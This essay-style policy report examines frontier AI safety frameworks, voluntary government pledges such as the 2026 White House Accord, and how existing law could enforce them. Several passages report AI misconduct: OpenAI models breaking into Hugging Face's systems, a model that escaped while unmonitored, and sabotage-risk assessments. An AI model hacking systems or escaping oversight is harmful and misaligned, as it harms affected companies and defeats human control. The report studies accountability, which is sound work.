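OpenAI's competitor clause allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That condition is weaker than it sounds, because if attackers can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little risk. Other developers could then make the same argument about OpenAI's model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the whole industry.

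Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, create a duty to delay only when competitors meet certain conditions. The two main clauses cover "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated R&D threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

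A single careless competitor close behind is enough to prevent both duties from arising. Uncertainty can also prevent them, because both clauses require clear or strong evidence before Anthropic has to stop. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgement. Doubt therefore mostly favours the developer, unlike in the cyberattack rule sketched earlier, where it counts against the developer.

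If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because competitors pose similar risks, it must publish a report that sets out what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards and explains how the comparison affected its decision. Its board must approve the report.

### Amendments and breaches

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the board approves them. The company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so it can remove a safeguard without advance notice. There were five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, each with an entry in a public changelog, which is better than the unexplained changes at some other companies.

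Companies sometimes amend a rule just as it begins to matter. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Before that, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The company reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using unguarded models, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by the few employees capable of it.

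The RSP sets no penalty for a breach. If an investigation confirms one, the company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and it must promptly tell the board if there is a material safety risk. It may also tell the public but doesn't have to.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in following its safety policy and judged that each posed minimal risk. One set of evaluations was three days late, and the new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin, and the new policy dropped the numerical margin. Some tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the company began to track such gaps. The disclosure was to Anthropic's credit, and a longer interval may well have produced better tests. But a policy does not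 bind a company as a contract would if the company can respond to a breach by changing the rule.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough from the capability thresholds or if the stricter safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with reports, roadmaps and clauses about competitors.

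Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had also come to think that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, because nobody yet knew which tests and safeguards those models would need.

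Karnofsky's reason has more to do with honesty, because he had felt pressure to find that models had not crossed a threshold. Anthropic's announcements from February 2026 suggest that this judgement had become a close one. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Although it had found that the model was below the threshold, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

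Karnofsky makes a serious argument against a pledge to pause, which is that the pledge may corrupt the test if an honest result would cost the company billions of dollars. Removing the pledge is one solution, but Anthropic could instead have kept it and let an outsider decide whether the threshold had been reached, as a good if-then rule would require. That wouldn't have solved the problem of competitors, but Karnofsky's argument still supports changing who decides more strongly than it supports dropping the pledge.

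Critics replied that if the commitment had always depended on what competitors did, the company could have written that down from the start. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety promises that reduced returns. Gallagher concludes that the pledge failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

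The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the dropped pledge among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. He also listed the company's separate compliance framework, which he said contained nothing binding about models used in-house. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Amodei's reply, which listed sacrifices the company had made, including supporting SB 53, filtering biology questions very aggressively and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were substantial. They are good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders are willing to do, but they don't oblige anyone to make similar decisions in the future.

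Williams and Freund value the new reports and roadmaps for their transparency, though these documents still rely largely on what the company chooses to report. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both sides seem to accept that a pledge to pause is unlikely to last if it binds only one company. They disagree about whether Anthropic should have kept the pledge until a competitor forced it to drop it.

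### What happened at the next threshold

Version 3 had a serious early test in August 2026, when Anthropic estimated in its Risk Report that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, just short of the automated R&D threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of the report and other internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that by METR's calculation the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

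On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think this model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

Both statements can be true, but together they leave it unclear what Anthropic now has to do. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects from future models, it can argue that no such model exists yet. The duty to delay can apply to an imminent model, but it also depends on the state of the competition. Some of Anthropic's forecasts are confidential, so outsiders lack the evidence to judge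 whether it made the decision too early or too late.

On 30 November Amodei announced a delay anyway. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company moved the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented it as a proactive measure and said no incident had prompted it.

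The delay weakens the claim that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding pledge, but it was voluntary. The company had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, so it can also resume at will. It may also change the rules again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an RSP update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

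### Who inside the company can object

Outsiders can't enforce these policies directly, so much depends on whether people inside the company can challenge management. Anthropic's policy sets out several ways to do so. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect some of the company's directors. Another is Anthropic's legal status as a Delaware public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects.

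| Mechanism | Who can use it | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer | Withhold approval of a model | Shares the decision with the chief executive |
| Board | The directors | Refuse a policy change or overrule management | Usually learns of a risk decision after management has made it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Demand an outside review, reject a proposed reviewer, or refuse a Risk Report that leans heavily on competitors' risks | The board only has to consult them on policy changes |
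| Staff reporting | Any employee | Start an investigation, anonymously if they wish | The company decides on the remedy |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Sue the directors for failing to balance the required interests | Courts give directors wide discretion |

The officer who approves models also handles complaints that the company has broken the policy. The policy reduces this conflict of interest somewhat by letting staff report instead to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by requiring that complaints about the officer also go to a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

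Employees may be the strongest check in practice, because at least 200 of them see the full Risk Reports and would notice a misleading public version. Before July 2026, the policy gave that access to all staff with regular clearance, but those outside the smaller group now get a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, an outside firm must also review whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

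The Trust gained the power to request reviews and approve reviewers in April 2026, but it may not have final control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share-offering documents that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares and can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He expects the Trust to take control only once enough founders have left, and sees it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the Trust can make a bad decision more visible but may be unable to stop one that the founders and employees support.

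Public benefit status protects the public less than its name suggests. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue over directors' balancing duty. Shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, so a stock market listing makes a suit much easier to bring. But directors generally satisfy the duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve. A judge could easily find that directors who released a risky model had weighed the public interest and reached a different conclusion from the shareholders suing them.

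OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, and it has made separate agreements with state attorneys general. Its Safety Advisory Group advises management on risks, and its Safety and Security Committee sits at board level. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it would take its findings to the advisory group and the committee. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, so its safety staff ultimately answer to a board with no such public benefit duty.

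### How twelve policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, compares companies' safety policies with risk management in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Its 65 weighted criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who oversees the process. It gives each company a percentage score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons that others can check.

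Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known solutions exist for much of the weakness. The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was widest in governance, where those practices would have earned 75% and the median company scored 20%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

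The researchers acknowledge that these scores measure the presence of written commitments, not their quality, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. The benchmark is also demanding for a young field, since nuclear operators had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it was safer than a company with 20%. The low scores are more informative about enforceability, because an auditor can't check a company's decisions against a policy that never defines acceptable risk.

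The scores are already out of date for some companies. Anthropic has since dropped its pause pledge, which would count as a loss under the study's criteria, but it has also added outside reviews and given the Trust new powers.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, linked the need for stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since made close monitoring of model output mandatory for its most capable training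 runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing power. A future management could drop the monitoring to save that computing power unless the new framework makes it a condition of training and gives someone outside management the power to insist on it.

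## Checking pledges made to governments

Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their own policies, but a company can't rewrite a promise to a government on its own. It can still ignore the promise, and even its reputation suffers only if someone notices. To check a pledge, an outsider needs a deadline, a public sign that the company has acted, and an agreed definition of failure. The pledges that leading developers made to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026 mostly lack these. The 2024 Seoul pledge came closest, but only for one of its promises.

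### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The three-page pledge lists eight commitments: to red-team their models with some outside help, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and work on "society's greatest challenges". The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

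The text had no deadlines, and its scope was narrow. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so on a literal reading Inflection had no obligations until it built a model that powerful. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody defined how much those regulations had to cover. Now that SB 53 requires some of the same reporting, a signatory could argue that part of its promise has expired.

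Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first comprehensive check. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence that the 16 companies had themselves published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

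The average score was 53%, and no company satisfied every indicator.

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
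| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

Adobe's figure may be a slip, because the paper's averages only work out if Adobe scored 50%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. That is surprising, since a reward only works if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

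A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that keeps its excellent security secret therefore gets the same score as a company with no security. Secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. But at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security indicators, so Wang and colleagues think the others could probably reveal more without much risk.

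Some scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, which added 13 percentage points to their overall scores. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the same goal. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises.

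The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations. They would have agreed on roughly half by chance, since about half the final scores were positive. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledge, which leaves unclear what counts as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy". If two researchers using the same rubric disagree this often, a company and its critics are unlikely to agree on whether it has broken the pledge.

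It is also unclear whether the pledge changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored much higher than those that signed in September, and the researchers suspect the early group's practices already suited the commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies do that anyway to attract customers.

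The researchers compare their results with those of the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven signatories what progress they had made after a year and got answers from all but Inflection. She found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Her findings largely match theirs, although she relied on the companies' own brief answers.

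### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Unlike the White House pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments set a deadline. The sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

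Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies, including ten of the sixteen.

| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a policy before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one between signing and the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published only a draft by the summit | xAI |
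| Not among the twelve | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The other two policies came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined the pledge later. Two other late signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, are not among the twelve. A company's absence from the count is strong evidence that it missed the deadline but doesn't prove that it wrote nothing. Some of the missing companies may have produced frameworks since, for instance to comply with the EU's code of practice.

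The deadline seems to have had some effect. Most of the companies that had no policy when they signed but later produced one published it in early February 2025, within days of the summit. Some might have done so anyway, but it is unlikely that so many would have picked the same week.

It is debatable whether xAI kept even this simple promise. It published a draft on the day the summit opened, but the draft covered only future models. xAI planned to revise it within three months but took until August. The company kept its promise if a draft counts as a framework, but the signatories had not agreed on whether it does, and nobody was responsible for deciding.

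The promises about a framework's contents are much harder to check. Companies pledged to set thresholds and conditions under which they would stop, yet several of the twelve policies lacked one or both. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a document that left out the most important part.

The promise not to deploy a dangerous model also depends on thresholds that each company chooses and can change. Anthropic's current policy allows it to continue in some cases if a careless competitor is close behind. This is hard to reconcile with its Seoul pledge, which made no exception for competitors. But Anthropic could answer that it has not yet released a model whose risks were intolerable by its own definition, and the Seoul pledge contains no other definition that critics could use.

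### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, although Microsoft had signed both earlier pledges.

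The one-page text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, describes four layers of controls and audits. The first layer is "robust internal controls" to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways, a provision that responds to incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. Nobody has defined "robust", so each company can decide what counts.

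The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The signatories agreed to "empower" this team. In the 2023 pledge, companies also agreed to "empower" trust and safety teams, but Wang and colleagues found enough evidence of this at only two companies, Google and Inflection. They looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which would be a reasonable test here too.

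In the third layer, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, this is the most interesting part of the Accord because management is no longer the only judge of its own controls. But the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods. Companies also don't have to publish the results, as PYMNTS points out. The public may therefore learn of an audit only if the company chooses to mention it.

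The fourth layer is a committee of independent board members who receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company deals with any problems. This could matter a great deal when a test delays a profitable release, because the committee would hear about the problem from someone other than the executives who want the release. But the Accord does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious fault.

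### Can a company break the Accord?

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements for the US government's foreign-investment committee. By law, those agreements have to be verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he objects that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. He writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike both words because they are unfalsifiable. The word "will" appears only in the promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices.

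That promise may also be the one the companies wanted most. Amodei had asked the government to relax antitrust law so that developers could work together on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal antitrust officials will leave such meetings alone, though he doesn't claim to know this was the intention.

Martin is mostly right about the wording, but the Accord ends with a stronger sentence, which declares that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that announced it would never hire an auditor would clearly be breaking its word. But one that put off hiring an auditor for three years could still claim to be committed, because the Accord has no deadline. So could one that hired a friendly auditor and showed it little. MercoPress cites two law professors with similar worries. Kimberlee Weatherall objected that companies could "define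 what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson warned that self-regulation might produce "only minimal safeguards".

Martin also raises an objection that better wording wouldn't answer. He argues that companies will slow down for safety only if safety failures cost them more than falling behind does, and that the Accord changes neither cost. He points to Anthropic's reported operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company losing that much needs new revenue, so it has a strong reason to spend any additional money on more capable models. He seems right about the Accord, though a public commitment with a clear test could raise the cost of failure a little by making it visible.

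Londono defends the Accord for the Cato Institute, arguing that its flexibility is an advantage when the technology changes so quickly. Developers can choose their auditors without waiting for the government to license any, and an audit can find a faulty process before it causes harm. If something goes wrong, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission may also be able to use existing law on deception against a company that breaks them. Over time, courts might treat the four layers as standard practice for the whole industry, including companies that never signed.

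California's legislature has already made company frameworks compulsory, partly because they had become common practice. The signatories also left open the possibility of turning their pledges into law, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps". According to the National Law Review, banks and listed companies already use the same sequence of internal controls, independent testing and board oversight. A general duty to have working controls might also last longer than a law that prescribes particular technical measures.

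But a court can only recognise a common practice if it can find out what companies do. If each of the six companies defines "robust" for itself and keeps its audits private, they may end up with six different practices instead of a common standard. The argument for flexibility is much stronger if the audits are public, but the Accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

Londono worries that an administration could exploit vagueness to punish a developer it dislikes with little justification. Nobody has decided which agency would judge whether controls are robust, what penalties it could impose, or whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. A clear definition of failure would protect companies as well as the public.

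### What had happened by December

For two months the Accord had no public timetable. Then on 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", met the signatories. Trump had created it in October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates the White House announced after the meeting.

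The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for implementing their internal controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review whether they are complying with the Accord.

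The new timetable is an improvement because it sets deadlines that a company can miss. As of early December, none of them had passed, so all the signatories had done under the timetable was agree to act. The announcement due on 31 December is the easiest item for an outsider to check, because it has to be public. A company could hire an auditor without telling anyone, and the reported terms don't specify what the minimum standards must contain. The board meeting is the weakest item, because a company that only promised to "aim" for a date can miss it without breaking its promise.

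It may also be unclear which company has the duty. Musk signed for xAI in September, but the White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting. Anyone checking the pledge would need to know whose board must set up the committee.

Meeting every deadline would not show how much the Accord achieved. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to using independent evaluators. These companies might have hired an auditor in December even without the Accord. A signatory that hired one after having no such plans would be better evidence of an effect.

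### Rewriting a promise so that outsiders can check it

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to guard model weights. They suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment.

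The Accord's third layer could follow this advice without becoming a law. The names and dates below are only illustrative.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Who | The company that trains the model, named in full, and its parent. |
| First date | By 31 December 2026, the company publishes its auditor's name, who pays the auditor, and a list of the controls the auditor will test. |
| Second date | By 30 June 2027, the company publishes the auditor's finding on each control: "working", "not working" or "could not tell", with the reason. |
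| Third date | By 31 August 2027, the company publishes the auditor's second finding on every control that was "not working". |
| Failure | The company has failed if it misses any of the dates, if the second finding on any control is still "not working", or if the auditor "could not tell" because the company withheld access. |
| Starting point | The first publication also states which of these controls and audits the company already had before September 2026. |

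A journalist without special access could check the first two dates on 1 July 2027 and the rest on 1 September, and two journalists would probably reach the same answer. The company could keep its security details private, because it only has to publish a finding on each control. The last row is included because nobody can tell what either White House pledge changed without knowing what the companies did before.

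Companies might refuse to sign a pledge like this, or sign only if the list of controls is very short. The second possibility matters because several companies met the Seoul pledge's deadline with thin documents. Negotiators should therefore settle the minimum list of controls before anyone signs.

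## Enforcing a public promise under existing law

Neither White House pledge names anyone who can enforce it, but general law still applies to a company's public promises. A false promise may deceive customers or investors. If a company fails to take a sensible precaution it promised, the promise may help a victim prove carelessness. Legislatures and courts developed these laws for other purposes, so each one covers only part of a safety promise.

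| | Deception | Securities fraud | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to prove | A statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly, which they relied on and which cost them money | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure |
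| Who may sue | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Investors who bought or sold, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | People who suffered the harm |
| Usual remedy | An order to stop, with penalties for breaching it | Damages for investors, or a government penalty | Damages |
| Main weakness | The company can openly withdraw the promise | Vague statements rarely count, and investors must have lost money | Somebody must usually be harmed first |

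Promissory estoppel and claims under a contract are separate routes, with their own requirements.

### Promises that deceive customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private parties can't sue under section 5.

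Suppose a developer states on its website that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and then releases one without the test. The FTC could easily show that the statement was false, but might find it harder to show that it was material to customers. A hospital choosing a supplier may care about the test, while someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may not. Most of the people a biological attack would kill are not the developer's customers.

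Promises about the future are also hard to enforce, because a company that changes its mind has not necessarily lied. The FTC has a stronger case if the company never intended to keep the promise, if the promise implied something false about the company's current practice, or if the company left the promise on its website while breaking it. The last is the easiest to prove, because the FTC needs only the web page and a record of what the company did.

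*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the first White House pledge, argues that the FTC could enforce that pledge. The companies' leaders had endorsed it in public, and several companies repeated it on their own websites. Some of its promises, such as testing models and reporting what they can do, were specific enough to act on immediately. Even where the pledge is vaguer, the commentary argues, a company can't always rely on a qualification that only a contract lawyer would notice, because the FTC looks at the "net impression" that a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer.

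The precedents are of limited help. The commentary cites many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, which governed transfers of Europeans' data to the US. In these cases, the FTC typically only had to check whether a company's certification was current. Checking whether a company has "prioritised" safety research is much harder. The commentary also acknowledges that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have rarely ruled on the limits of its power.

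A case against Google shows how successful enforcement works. In 2010 Google used information from Gmail to launch a social network called Buzz. Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose, and the FTC charged that it had not asked. Under a 2011 settlement, Google had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and run a privacy programme, with independent audits every two years, for 20 years. In 2012 the FTC alleged that Google had breached the settlement order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking and by falsely claiming to follow an industry code on advertising. Google paid $22.5 million, about five hours' worth of its 2011 revenue, without admitting liability.

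Penalties for breaching an FTC order can be large. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaching an earlier privacy order. The maximum is more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. However, a company's first deceptive statement usually carries no fine under section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money in court.

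For AI safety, the settlement order could matter more than the money. A developer that settled a case about a false testing claim might have to run a real testing programme and pay an outside assessor to check it for 20 years. That would make a previously unenforceable policy legally binding, but only because the company was caught making a false claim.

A company can avoid all this by openly changing its policy before it changes its conduct. Anthropic published its February 2026 policy, so customers who read it would know that the pledge to pause no longer applied. People who acted on an old promise have some protection. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to data that it had collected under a stricter one. A customer who paid for a year's access to a model because of a safety promise might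 make a similar argument, but someone who only felt safer because of the promise could not.

### State consumer law

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many are stronger than section 5. State attorneys general can often obtain penalties for a first violation, and customers can often sue too.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Most of the allegations concern harm to children and other vulnerable users of ChatGPT, but the states also allege that OpenAI misled users about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it has protections for younger users and will keep improving them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

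Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want to restrict its work on self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court that found ChatGPT's advertising misleading would normally order OpenAI to correct it, so the restriction probably depends on the states' other claim, that OpenAI has created a public nuisance. If a court imposed the restriction, it would go further than any promise in OpenAI's own policies.

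### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry opened in the summer. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts.

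On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and material on their privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands.

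The inquiry also covers METR, which helped both companies analyse safety incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony.

The FTC could bring a case without relying on any promise. An act is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the act's benefits. This definition might cover an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies must answer for harm done by their chatbots. He also said that logs showed the systems had followed instructions rather than acted on their own. His view makes it harder for a company to blame its model, but it may also mean that he is less interested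 in whether safeguards against loss of control work.

### Promises that mislead investors

Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They must have bought or sold the company's securities, and they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because of it. If the shares trade in an active market, courts usually presume reliance, because the price is supposed to reflect what the company has said in public. The SEC can also sue, and it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

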